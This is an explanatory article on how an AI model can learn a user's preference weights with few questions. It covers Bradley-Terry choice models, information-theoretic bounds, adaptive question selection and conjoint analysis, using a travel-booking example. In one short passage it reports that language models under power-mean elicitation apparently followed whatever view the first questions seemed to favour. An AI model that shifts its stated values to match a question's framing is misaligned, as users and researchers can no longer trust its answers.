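# How few questions an AI needs to learn what a user values

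## What is an AI trying to learn when it asks about someone's values?

Preference elicitation is the practice of finding out what a person wants by asking questions. Market researchers use it to design products, and statisticians and decision theorists have developed ways to choose the questions well. An AI system that books a trip or drafts a letter for someone faces the same task, but its users have less patience for a long questionnaire because they turn to an assistant to save effort.

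Asking too few questions and asking too many both cause problems. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) point out in *When to Ask a Question* that a language model given an incomplete request fills in the rest from what it knows about people in general. This favours majority tastes and serves users with unusual tastes worst. More questions would correct this, but each one takes effort to answer, and people leave. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) paid people to judge moral dilemmas in five sessions of 60 questions each. Of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks, 132 finished all five. The sessions were spread over as long as two weeks, so weariness with the questions probably doesn't fully explain the dropout, but few assistants could count on a user to complete even one such session.

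### Three unknown weights

Consider an assistant that books trips. It has found two ways for a user to reach a city:

| | Cost | Travel time | Carbon emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | $140 | 4 hours | 180 kg |
| Train | $200 | 8 hours | 20 kg |

Cost, time and emissions are the *features*, the measurable properties in which the options differ. To make them comparable, the assistant turns each into a score from 0 (the worst it expects to see) to 1 (the best). Suppose costs run from $300 down to $100, times from 10 hours down to 2, and emissions from 200 kg down to 0. The flight then scores 0.8 on cost, 0.75 on time and 0.1 on emissions. The train scores 0.5, 0.25 and 0.9.

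A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. The simplest one here is a weighted sum:

U(trip) = w_cost × cost score + w_time × time score + w_emissions × emissions score

The assistant does not know the user's three weights. None of them is negative, which assumes that nobody wants a more expensive, slower or more polluting trip for its own sake. They sum to 1, because only their relative sizes affect which trip has the highest utility. A user with weights of 0.5 for cost, 0.3 for time and 0.2 for emissions gets a utility of 0.645 from the flight and 0.505 from the train, so the assistant should book the flight. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the utilities are 0.37 and 0.69, and the assistant should book the train.

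### From utility to an answer

A *query* is one question to the user, such as "flight or train?". If people always picked the option with the higher utility, a single answer would rule out every set of weights that puts the other trip ahead. They don't, so most systems use a formula for the chance of each answer. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(user picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

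Here β is a positive number that measures how consistently the user follows their utility function. The chance depends only on the difference between the two utilities, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. AI developers use the same formula to turn people's choices between pairs of model outputs into a scoring program for training. If β is 10, the user whose utilities were 0.645 and 0.505 picks the flight about 80% of the time, and the user with the heavy emissions weight picks the train about 96% of the time.

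The remaining 20% and 4% are *response error*, the chance that an answer does not match the person's underlying preference. In this formula, the error rate rises to 50% as the options approach a tie and falls as they move apart. Real answers roughly follow this pattern. In the dilemmas that Keswani and colleagues used, more than 400 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and they saw some pairs repeatedly. Participants changed their answer to the same pair 6–20% of the time on average, and more often on pairs they found harder.

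The formula assumes that each option has one fixed utility and that the noise in a comparison follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavy tails), as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains. Some of the kidney participants seem to have changed how they weighed the patients between sessions, so for them there was no fixed utility to find.

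### Before and after the answer

The *prior* is the system's set of probabilities over what a user might value before an answer comes in, and the *posterior* is the same set afterwards. A real system would spread its probabilities over every possible combination of weights. Four profiles are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Profile | Weights (cost, time, emissions) | Prior | Chance of answering "train" | Posterior after "train" |
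|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 25% | 9% | 4% |
| Hurried | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 25% | 4% | 2% |
| Green on a budget | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 25% | 91% | 45% |
| Green | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 25% | over 99% | 49% |

The chances in the fourth column come from the Bradley–Terry formula, again with β at 10. The assistant gets the posterior by Bayes' rule, multiplying each prior by the chance that such a user would answer "train" and rescaling the results to sum to 100%. After this one answer, the two green profiles together have 94% of the probability.

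*Entropy* measures how uncertain the system still is, in bits. For probabilities p, it is the sum of −p × log₂ p. Four equally likely profiles have an entropy of 2 bits, and two reliable yes/no answers could identify the right one. After the answer "train", the entropy is about 1.33 bits. An error-free answer would have left exactly 1 bit, so response error reduced the information gained by a third. Asking about the same two trips again would do little to distinguish between the green profiles. Asking the user to choose between two trips with the same travel time, one cheaper and the other less polluting, would do more.

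The *question budget*, the number of questions the system may ask before it must act, can be very small compared with what there is to learn. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), the system could ask five questions about 15 possible preferences, of which a typical user cared about only two to four.

Their system also had no earlier data about the user (a *cold start*), so it relied entirely on its prior until the first answer. Priors vary widely in quality. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) tested several on a Swiss survey in which travellers chose between train, car and a proposed underground maglev line that differed in time and cost. Without data on a traveller's earlier choices, an uninformed prior predicted 26% of that traveller's choices correctly, which is worse than guessing (35%). A prior that a language model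 supplied from a short profile of the traveller reached 62.5%, and one fitted to other travellers' choices and characteristics reached 70%. The uninformed prior treated a liking for high fares as no less likely than a dislike of them, which the rule in the earlier travel example that no weight is negative would have ruled out.

### How much does the system need to know?

The travel assistant could be trying to learn the weights themselves, to predict what this user would choose on other trips, or to make one good booking today. These goals require different numbers of questions.

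Recovering the weights is the most demanding goal, and often an unnecessary one. A user with weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and another with 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21 would agree about almost every pair of trips, so an assistant that confused them would still predict either one's choices well. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores each simulated method on both the distance between the learned weights and the true ones and the share of 1,000 new comparisons that the learned weights predict correctly.

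*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) shows how trying to learn the weights themselves wastes questions. The standard method picks the question that most reduces entropy over all the weights, as if every weight were equally worth knowing. But if nearly all the available trips have similar emissions, the emissions weight hardly affects any choice, so questions about it help little. Ellis and colleagues instead picked questions for their effect on the resulting choices, and did up to 85% better than the standard method at learning preferences that carried over to new settings. They tested this on a synthetic task, a simulated assistive robot and language data.

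The assistant may need to know even less for a single booking. With the scores above, the flight has the higher utility for anyone whose emissions weight is below 0.27, and the train for anyone above 0.39, however the rest of the weight is split between cost and time. That split matters only for emissions weights between those two values. If there are just two trips, the assistant can ask the user to pick one, but with 15 it cannot ask about all 105 pairs.

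*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) presents a procedure for this case. It starts with enough comparisons to link all the options, re-ranks them after each answer, and then compares the current leader with the highest-ranked option it has not yet been compared with. The questions stop once there is at most a 10% chance that the leader falls more than 5% short of the best option. In simulations that allowed up to two further comparisons per option after the initial set, this rule saved 11–36% of those further comparisons. Among the runs it stopped, the leader fell more than 5% short in at most 9.5%. The drawback is that the system learns little about the options it discards, so an assistant that has learned just enough to book today's train may have to start almost from scratch for the user's next trip.

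### Tastes, preferences and values

Experiments that report how many questions an AI needs to learn "what the user values" have often measured different things. Bose and colleagues studied preferences about how an assistant writes its answer, such as the level of detail, the tone and the use of analogies. The Swiss travellers had preferences about outcomes, namely time and money. Participants in the kidney study gave moral judgements, which Keswani and colleagues define in their 2024 paper as views about the right thing to do when others may be harmed. Of the travel assistant's three weights, those on cost and time are matters of self-interest for most people, while the weight on emissions may well be a moral commitment.

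Success at learning one kind of value or preference is weak evidence that an AI can learn another. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tested whether language models can judge responses according to a user's profile of values and style preferences. The values came from the World Values Survey, an international poll on moral, religious and political beliefs. When a user's values favored one response and their style preferences favored another, the models tended to choose the one in the preferred style. So even if five questions are enough to learn that someone likes short answers, five may not be enough to learn their politics. Whether people's answers predict their behavior is a separate question.

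Some philosophers and AI researchers object to this whole approach. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences leave out much of what values mean to the people who hold them, and that a utility function ignores the possibility that some values have no common scale. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes a similar objection and adds that current training methods treat preferences as uniform and unchanging. In the travel example, a user who thinks flying is wrong has no exchange rate between dollars and kilograms of carbon. The weighted sum can only put a heavy weight on emissions, so if she cares about money at all, the assistant will still favour the plane when the train is expensive enough. The weighted sum seems a fair approximation for trading cost against time. The objection is much stronger for moral values,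 where the importance of one feature can also depend on another. For example, a patient's dependants might count for more if the patient is young.

### Kinds of question

A pairwise choice ("flight or train?") shows which option the user prefers and, through the Bradley–Terry formula, gives some evidence of how strongly they prefer it. It doesn't show whether the user thinks either trip is good, because the formula uses only the difference between the two utilities.

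A rating ("how good is this train, out of ten?") does carry that information, and it is quick to give. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) finds that ratings are useful early on, for finding roughly which options are good, and that comparisons are better later, for separating the close contenders. Ratings also tend to cluster at the top of the scale, and a user who gives three trips ten out of ten has not told the assistant which to book. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary neutral option, whose level the system learns as it goes. For the same total effort, using both ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone when the order of the best options mattered most.

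A ranking packs several comparisons into one answer; an ordering of four trips contains six. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018), ranking led to better options after fewer queries than pairwise choice did. But a ranking takes longer to give, and Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, measured how much longer. Their task was to teach a program which words are positive and which negative. They timed human volunteers, then simulated the teaching with answers derived from human data:

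| Query | Seconds per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 |
| Pick one word of four and label it | 6.5 | 468 |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 |

Ranking needs by far the fewest answers, so it is the best choice when the number of questions is limited. Multiplying the columns gives a total time of about 95 minutes for labelling, 55 for ranking and 51 for picking, so picking is slightly better than ranking when time is limited.

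Unlike the closed formats, an open question ("what matters to you on this trip?") can reveal a feature the assistant never listed, such as a fear of flying or a meeting at nine. But the reply is harder to use. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a user with a given set of weights will choose "train", but not the probability that they will write a sentence about hating airports. The system therefore needs another step, now usually a language model, to turn the reply into evidence about the weights.

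## What is the smallest number of answers that could be enough?

Three yes/no answers can come out in eight different ways, and k answers in 2^k ways. To tell N possible users apart, an assistant needs a different combination of answers from each of them. So 2^k must be at least N, which means k must be at least log₂ N, whichever yes/no questions the assistant asks.

Suppose the travel assistant wants each of the three weights to the nearest 0.1. There are 66 ways to divide a total of 1 into three such weights, and log₂ 66 is 6.04, so the assistant needs at least seven error-free answers to be sure of finding the right set. With ideal questions, six answers would be enough for 62 of the 66 sets. In steps of 0.01 there are 5,151 possible sets, 78 times as many, but the minimum rises only to 13.

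To get close to this minimum, the assistant needs questions that split the remaining possibilities about evenly. "Flight or train?" is a good first question because 36 of the 66 sets of weights favour the flight and 30 the train, so the answer provides 0.99 bits on average. A question with the same answer for 60 of the 66 sets provides only 0.44 bits on average.

### Answers with errors

Response error raises the minimum. Information theorists model it as a noisy channel. In the game that *Unequal Error Protection Querying Policies for the Noisy 20 Questions Problem* (2016) describes, one player always answers correctly, but the channel flips each answer with probability p before it reaches the other player. The most that one answer can then carry is the channel's *capacity*:

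1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A question that splits the probability evenly brings exactly this much information on average, according to *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021). With 10% errors the capacity is 0.53 bits, and with 25% errors it is 0.19. Dividing the bits the assistant needs by the capacity gives the new minimum:

| Precision of the weights | Possible sets | Answers needed, no errors | With 10% errors | With 25% errors |
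|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 23.3 |
| 0.1 | 66 | 6.0 | 11.4 | 32.0 |
| 0.01 | 5,151 | 12.3 | 23.2 | 65.3 |

Learning weights to the nearest 0.1 therefore takes at least about 12 answers if the user errs 10% of the time, and about 32 if they err 25% of the time. The lower error rate looks more realistic, because participants in the kidney study changed their answers to repeated questions 6–20% of the time. Someone whose errors are independent would contradict themselves on 18% of repeated questions at a 10% error rate, and on 37.5% at a 25% error rate.

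Known methods need more answers than the theoretical lower bound. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, review ways to find a point on an ordered list when some answers are wrong. One method tracks the probability that the target is at each place on the list. Each question is which side of the median the target lies on, and each answer updates the probabilities. For 66 places, 10% errors and a 95% chance of success, the formula they cite guarantees an average of about 25 questions. Asking seven questions five times each and taking the majority answer to each is worse, since it takes 35 questions and still fails about 6% of the time.

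The capacity formula holds only if errors are independent and equally likely on every question. People's errors may not be independent, because people may repeat their mistakes. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, call these persistent errors and show that they can make it impossible to recover a person's exact ranking, no matter how many questions the person answers. The formula also assumes stable preferences, which some of the kidney participants seem not to have had. Most surveys couldn't detect this instability, because researchers usually ask each person about their moral preferences only once, as *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) points out.

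### Halving the range

Adaptive questioning, in which each question depends on the earlier answers, saves the most questions when only one number is unknown. If a user doesn't care about emissions, the assistant only has to find how they divide their weight between cost and time. It offers two trips, one costing $50 more and taking two hours less. Both differences are worth 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scores, so the user should pick the faster trip if their time weight is above 0.5. If they pick it, the assistant raises the price of saving two hours to $150, which tests whether the weight is above 0.75. If they don't, it offers to save them six hours for $50, which tests whether the weight is above 0.25. Each answer halves the range, so after seven answers it is about 0.008 wide.

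Getting within 0.01 of the user's true weight takes roughly 100 random questions, because after n of them the nearest one on either side of that weight is about 1/n away on average. Spacing the questions evenly in advance would still require 99, most of which would test weights that the first few answers had already ruled out. *Active Learning of Halfspaces under a Margin Assumption* (2011) explains that, in general, the number of halving questions grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. Making the estimate ten times more precise adds three or four halving questions, but it multiplies the number of random ones by ten.

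With real people, the last few halvings are much harder than the first because the user values the two options more and more equally. In the Bradley–Terry model with β at 10, a user with a time weight of 0.52 would pay $50 to save two hours only 52.5% of the time, and the answer would provide less than 0.002 bits. The assistant can learn more by asking about larger amounts of money and time. Paying $200 to save eight hours has the same break-even weight of 0.5, but this user would choose the faster trip 60% of the time, and the answer would provide about 16 times as much information.

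### More weights and longer lists

With several weights, a choice between two trips depends on whether the weighted sum of their score differences is positive or negative. Mathematicians call such a rule a *halfspace*, because it divides the space of possible trips into two halves. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, explain that learning a halfspace with d weights takes on the order of d log(1/ε) bits, where ε is now the share of cases that the learned rule gets wrong. For rules like the travel assistant's, adaptive methods need only a constant multiple of this number of answers, if the available comparisons are spread evenly enough in all directions. With ten weights and an error of 1%, d log(1/ε) is about 66. Doubling the number of weights doubles this figure, while halving the error adds only ten.

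Random comparisons are again much less efficient. In *As you like it* (2018), where the task is to locate a user's ideal item in a space of several features, the number of random comparisons needed grows in proportion to 1/ε rather than log(1/ε).

Asking "Would you take this trip?" can be much worse than asking "Which of these two trips do you prefer?". The answer depends on the user's cut-off for accepting a trip as well as on the weights, and if the user would accept only one trip in 100, the assistant will need about 100 questions to get its first yes. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that in such cases, choosing questions adaptively from a list of existing options is barely better than choosing them at random, unless the list is exponentially long. If the assistant can invent the options, it still has to find the first yes, but after that the number of questions again grows slowly as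 ε shrinks.

Ranking a long list can take far fewer answers if the user's preferences depend on just a few features. If 100 trips could be ranked in any order, finding the user's ranking would take at least 525 comparisons. Jamieson and Nowak assume that each item has a known position in a space of d dimensions, and that people rank items by how close they are to a personal ideal point. For 100 trips in three dimensions, only about 19 billion orders are then possible, and the minimum falls to 35 comparisons.

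Their algorithm takes the items in random order and asks for a comparison only if earlier answers don't already settle it. Each answer can shrink the region that could contain the ideal point, which leaves fewer comparisons unsettled. For n items in d dimensions, the average number of comparisons it asks for grows like d log n. With 100 items, choosing pairs at random would require nearly all 4,950 of them. In simulations with 100 items, up to 100 dimensions and error-free answers, the algorithm never used more than twice the minimum number of comparisons.

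Human judgements gave a less tidy result. Jamieson and Nowak used people's ratings of how similar 100 sounds were, and ranked the sounds by their similarity to each one in turn. An error-tolerant version of the algorithm, using a two-dimensional map of the sounds, needed answers about 14.5% of the pairs. It put 31% of the pairs in the wrong order, not far above the 23% that the map itself got wrong. Adding a third dimension lowered these error rates only slightly, to 29% and 21%.

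### When no question splits the possibilities evenly

Sometimes no question comes close to halving the possibilities. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) gives an extreme case in which each possibility would produce a "yes" to only one question. A travel assistant would face this case if its user refused to fly with exactly one of 64 airlines and it could ask about only one airline at a time. Each "no" would eliminate a single airline, so the search could take 63 questions. If the assistant could ask about groups of airlines, such as "is it one of these 32?", six questions would be enough.

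The travel assistant has a stronger guarantee if it can make up trips. For rules like its weighted sum, Nowak proves that always asking the question that splits the remaining possibilities most evenly finds the right one of N possibilities in at most about 1.7 × log₂ N error-free answers, rounded up. For the 66 sets of weights, that means at most 11 answers, compared with the floor of seven. The guarantee no longer holds if the assistant can only offer trips that are on sale. *Active Learning of Halfspaces under a Margin Assumption* describes sets of options with three features for which every adaptive method needs at least 1/ε answers.

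Planning the best possible sequence of questions is also computationally intractable in general. Most practical methods are therefore *greedy*: they pick the question that looks best now, without planning further ahead. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identify a condition under which this works reasonably well. Write Δ(q | answers) for the average benefit of asking question q after the answers so far. The problem is *adaptive submodular* if

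Δ(q | earlier answers) ≥ Δ(q | earlier answers plus any others)

The condition means that asking other questions first never makes a question more useful on average. It holds if all the possibilities are equally likely, the answers contain no errors, and the benefit of a question is the total probability of the wrong possibilities that its answer rules out.

With a fixed question budget, the greedy method then achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the average benefit of the best possible strategy. This guarantee is weak. Five perfect halving questions would rule out 97% of the probability, and 63% of that is 61%, less than the 75% that two such questions would rule out.

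Golovin and Krause first claimed that the greedy method finds the single right possibility with at most 1 + ln Q times as many questions as the best strategy, where Q is the total benefit it has to reach. After other researchers found a flaw in the proof, they replaced this bound with its square, (1 + ln Q)². *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) disproved that version too, with a small example in which the greedy method needs 15% more questions than the best strategy although the bound allows no excess.

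*Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) shows that, for N equally likely possibilities, the greedy method needs on average at most 4(1 + ln(N − 1)) times as many questions as the best strategy. With 66 sets of weights, this factor is about 21, so the bound allows more questions than checking the sets one by one would take.

In practice the greedy method does far better than its guarantee. Al-Thani and colleagues used it to identify toxins by asking about their symptoms. With 79 symptoms to ask about, it told 405 toxins apart in an average of 8.7 questions, which is the theoretical minimum. With only 15 randomly chosen symptoms, it stayed within 4% of the minimum. They had filled in missing symptoms at random, which may have made it easier to find questions that split the toxins evenly, but the gap is still very large.

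### How much should the worst-off count?

Some moral views come down to one unknown number too, at least on paper. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, look at how a decision-maker trades off harm to some groups against harm to others. They assume that the decision-maker scores each outcome with a *power mean*:

M = (w₁s₁^p + … + wₙsₙ^p)^(1/p)

Here s is the harm to each group and w is the group's weight, which the system already knows. The unknown is p. At p = 1 the score is the average harm, which is what a utilitarian would minimise. As p rises, the worst-hit group counts for more, and when p is infinite, only that group counts.

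Suppose plan A does 6 units of harm to each of two equally weighted groups, while plan B does 10 to one and none to the other. A utilitarian prefers B, because its average harm is 5 rather than 6. Someone who cares only about the worst-off group prefers A. The preference switches from B to A at a p of about 1.36, so a single choice between the plans shows whether the decision-maker's p is above or below that value. The system can then narrow the range much as the travel assistant did. Becquey and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the precision, and that no method can do fundamentally better.

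Becquey and colleagues tried the procedure on four language models. It took no more than 10 comparisons on average, and never more than 25, to reach a precision of 0.0001. But the result depended on where the search began. In a disaster-relief scenario, all the models came out close to utilitarian when the search started at p = 1, and more egalitarian when it started at infinity. The researchers suspect that the models were going along with whatever view the first questions seemed to favour. So the search probably didn't find a rule that the models consistently follow, and the experiment didn't test the procedure on people.

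Asking well-chosen questions still has an advantage over studying past choices. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) show that a system can learn power means from a policy maker's past choices, even noisy ones, but the number of choices their guarantee requires grows polynomially rather than logarithmically.

### Getting below the floor

A system needs at least seven answers if it must recover the weights in full, starts with 66 equally likely sets of weights, and asks yes/no questions. Relaxing any of these conditions lowers the minimum.

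With a good prior, the average number of yes/no questions can be as low as the prior's entropy. If the possibilities have a natural order, *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) shows that two simple kinds of question ("is it below this value?" and "is it this value?") are enough to get within one question of that limit. Suppose half of all users share the same set of weights, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 65 sets. The entropy is then 4.0 bits instead of 6.04. Answers from other people can supply such a prior, but it reduces the number of questions only for typical users. Someone with unusual weights still has to answer about seven.

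A coarser goal, such as making one good booking, lowers the minimum number of answers needed for every user. Picking the best of 15 trips takes at least four yes/no answers instead of seven.

A question with more than two possible answers can provide more than one bit. A choice among four trips carries up to 2 bits, and a ranking of four carries up to 4.6, because there are 24 possible orders. Two error-free rankings could in principle distinguish all 66 sets of weights. Real rankings carry less because some orders are much more likely than others. For example, almost nobody will put a slow, expensive and polluting trip first.

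## How does adaptive conjoint analysis choose the next comparison?

With one unknown weight, the assistant can halve the possibilities by testing the middle of the range. With three or more weights, many questions split the possibilities in half, and some are much more useful than others. Market researchers faced this problem long before AI developers did, because they also have to learn many weights from people who soon lose patience.

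Their standard tool is *conjoint analysis*, a survey method that infers how much people value each feature of a product from how they choose among or rate products that differ in several features. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) traces the method to mathematical psychology. Each feature has a few *levels*, such as prices of $100, $200 and $300. A level's *partworth* is the utility it contributes to the product. For a traveller with a cost weight of 0.5, these three prices have partworths of 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Most conjoint studies estimate a separate partworth for every level. This avoids assuming that the second $100 saved matters as much as the first, but it leaves more numbers to learn.

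Early studies asked people to rate complete products. Most studies now use *choice-based* conjoint analysis, in which people pick one product from a small set, because this is closer to how they shop. Researchers normally fix the questions in advance, often with an *orthogonal* design, which varies the features independently so that their effects are easy to separate. Few people answer enough questions to reveal their own partworths, so researchers usually combine the answers of many respondents. Combined answers are good enough for pricing a camera, but the travel assistant has to learn what one user values.

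Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA), a program that Richard Johnson of Sawtooth Software described in 1987, was an early attempt to tailor the questions to each person. Netzer and Srinivasan (2011) explain how it works in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*. People first rate how desirable each level is and how much each feature matters, and ACA turns these ratings into rough partworths. It then shows pairs of partly described products and asks how strongly the person prefers one to the other, on a nine-point scale. It picks pairs that have nearly equal utility under its current estimates. If a traveller's ratings suggested weights of 0.5 for cost and 0.3 for time, ACA might compare a trip that costs $60 less with one that takes four hours less, since both differences would be worth 0.15.

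### Cutting up a triangle

ACA works from a single best guess of the weights, while the *polyhedral method* keeps track of every set of weights that fits the answers so far. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004) developed the version for plain choices in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*.

The travel assistant's three weights sum to 1, so every possible set of weights is a point in a triangle. At the three corners, the user cares only about cost, only about time or only about emissions. With more features, the triangle becomes a many-sided solid, or polyhedron. The method repeats four steps:

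1. Find the region's *analytic centre*, the point for which the product of the distances to all the edges is largest. This is the current estimate of the weights.
2. Fit an ellipse around the centre that roughly matches the region's shape, and find its longest axis.
3. Treat the two ends of this axis as two imaginary users. Among trips that would be worth about the same to a user at the centre, find the one that each imaginary user would like best.
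4. Ask the real user to choose between these trips, and discard all the weights that disagree with the answer.

The full triangle is symmetrical, so its ellipse is a circle with no longest axis, and the first cut can run in any direction through the centre. The $140 flight and the $200 train from the earlier example provide such a cut, because a user who weighed all three features equally would value both at 0.55. The line where the two options tie runs from the cost–emissions edge, at an emissions weight of 0.27, to the time–emissions edge, at just under 0.39. If the user picks the train, the assistant discards the 55% of the triangle on the flight's side and keeps a smaller triangle around the emissions corner. The weights at the centre of this smaller triangle are 0.24 for cost, 0.21 for time and 0.55 for emissions.

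This smaller triangle is longest in the direction that trades cost against emissions. One end of the axis represents a user with a weight of 0.58 on cost and 0.29 on emissions, and the other a user with nothing on cost and 0.74 on emissions. The assistant can separate them with these trips:

| | Cost | Travel time | Carbon emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | $100 | 8 hours | 90 kg |
| Direct train | $260 | 8 hours | 20 kg |

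Both trips are worth about 0.60 to a user at the centre. The second line starts on the cost–emissions edge, at an emissions weight of 0.70, and runs down to the first line. If the user pays $160 extra for the train, the assistant discards the part of the region where cost matters most. The remaining region has four sides and 24% of the original triangle's area. The estimated weights become 0.10 for cost, 0.19 for time and 0.70 for emissions.

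Cutting the region through its centre makes the two answers about equally likely, which Toubia, Hauser and Simester call *choice balance*. Most users still have a clear favourite, because the two trips are equally good only for someone exactly at the centre. Cutting across the longest axis reduces the uncertainty where it is greatest. A cut along that axis would also halve the region, but the remaining half would be long and thin, and the assistant would still know little about how the user trades cost against emissions.

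Crossing the long axis also makes the answers more reliable, because the possible users near its two ends have strong and opposite preferences. In the Bradley–Terry model with β at 10, one imaginary user would pick the coach 97% of the time, and the other would pick the train 93% of the time. Sauré and Vielma (2019), in *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, calculated that for an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide, a cut across the long axis leaves a region about 20% smaller than a cut across the short one, allowing for response error.

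### Tests with simulated and real customers

The first polyhedral questions asked for graded answers, as ACA does. In *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, Toubia, Simester and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 330 people to a web survey with ACA, polyhedral or fixed questions. Each person then received $100 to spend on one of five new laptop bags, and kept the bag and the change. The researchers tested how well the survey answers predicted people's responses to extra questions and which bag they bought, and found strong support for the polyhedral questions. In simulations of short surveys, polyhedral questions were best or tied for best in every condition. Fixed questions sometimes did better in simulations of longer surveys.

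With plain choices, the results were more mixed. In a 2004 simulation by Toubia, Hauser and Simester, each simulated person answered 16 questions. Each question offered four products, which varied on four features with four levels each. The simulation varied how accurately people answered and how much they differed, with 1,000 simulated people in each condition. The table shows the typical error in the partworths, as a share of their average size, when each person's partworths were estimated from only their own answers. The "customised" questions were designed to suit the average person in a simulated pretest.

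| Answers | People | Random | Orthogonal | Customised | Polyhedral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Very different | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Accurate | Similar | 0.86 | 0.82 | 1.01 | 0.57 |
| Error-prone | Very different | 1.12 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Error-prone | Similar | 1.21 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.10 |

When people answered accurately, polyhedral questions reduced the estimation error by a third compared with random ones. When people made many mistakes, polyhedral questions still did best if preferences varied widely, but orthogonal questions did best if preferences were similar. With similar preferences, there was less to gain from tailoring questions to each person, and early mistakes led to poorly chosen later questions.

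The advantage was much smaller when the researchers estimated the partworths with *hierarchical Bayes*, a statistical method that uses everyone's answers to improve each person's estimate. With accurate answers, polyhedral questions produced estimates with only 4–6% less error than random ones. With error-prone answers, they did slightly worse than all three alternatives. Choosing the questions well therefore matters most for a system that knows only what its one user has told it.

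Toubia, Hauser and Simester also used the method in a real web survey about executive-education programmes at a business school. The 354 respondents answered 12 questions each, choosing each time among four programmes described by eight features. Of those who started the choice questions, 95% finished them. Because the school needed a single survey, everyone got polyhedral questions, so there were no other question types to compare them with. The respondents' consistency averaged 1.5 on a scale where the simulated groups were at 0.5 and 3, so on average they fell between the conditions where the method did well and those where it did poorly.

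The study confirmed that real answers were hard to predict, as choice balance requires. At each stage, the current estimate correctly predicted about a quarter of the later choices, which is what guessing would achieve with four options.

The features had three or four levels each, giving 11,664 possible programmes and 18 unknown partworths. If every answer left exactly a quarter of the region, it would take nine answers to halve the region's width in all 18 directions, and after 12 it would still be about 40% as wide as at the start. In the travel triangle, which has only two dimensions, a single four-way choice could halve the width in both directions.

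### When an answer is wrong

The polyhedral method treats every answer as certain. The user called "green on a budget", with weights of 0.4 for cost, 0.1 for time and 0.5 for emissions, prefers the $100 coach to the $260 train, but with β at 10 there is a 19% chance that they will pick the train. If they do, the assistant permanently rules out their true weights, and no later answer can raise its estimate of the cost weight above 0.30. With an error rate of 10%, someone who answers 12 questions has a 72% chance of making at least one such mistake.

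*Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) fixes this by making the cuts reversible. If the system assumes that 90% of answers are correct, then after a choice between two trips it puts 80% of the probability on the part of the region that agrees with the answer and spreads the other 20% over the whole region as before. The rejected half keeps about 10% of the probability, so later answers can bring it back. This method takes a lot of computation. Each answer can either cut the region or leave it whole, so 16 answers produce 65,536 overlapping regions. The program works through them from most to least likely until it reaches its time limit, which was one second in the survey.

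In simulations with eight questions per person, this change alone helped only a little, reducing the error by 1–3% when the researchers estimated the partworths with hierarchical Bayes. Adding a population-based prior raised the reduction to 2.5–11%, but the simulation gave the method an approximation of the true population, which a real system would not have.

The same researchers then surveyed 2,255 wine enthusiasts in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Each person answered two sets of questions that different methods had designed, with ten designed questions per set. Later they ranked six cases of wine, with a 1 in 200 chance of winning one (for legal reasons, the Australians' prize was hypothetical). The researchers measured how well the survey predicted each ranking, with 1 as a perfect correlation:

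| Comparison | Adaptive questions | Non-adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original polyhedral and orthogonal, Australia and New Zealand | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Probabilistic polyhedral and customised, Australia and New Zealand | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Probabilistic polyhedral and customised, United States | 0.30 | 0.29 |

This was the first test of whether choice-based polyhedral questions predict what people choose outside the survey questions. Both versions beat their rivals, but the margins were small and, with all the countries combined, fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Results differed much more between countries than between methods.

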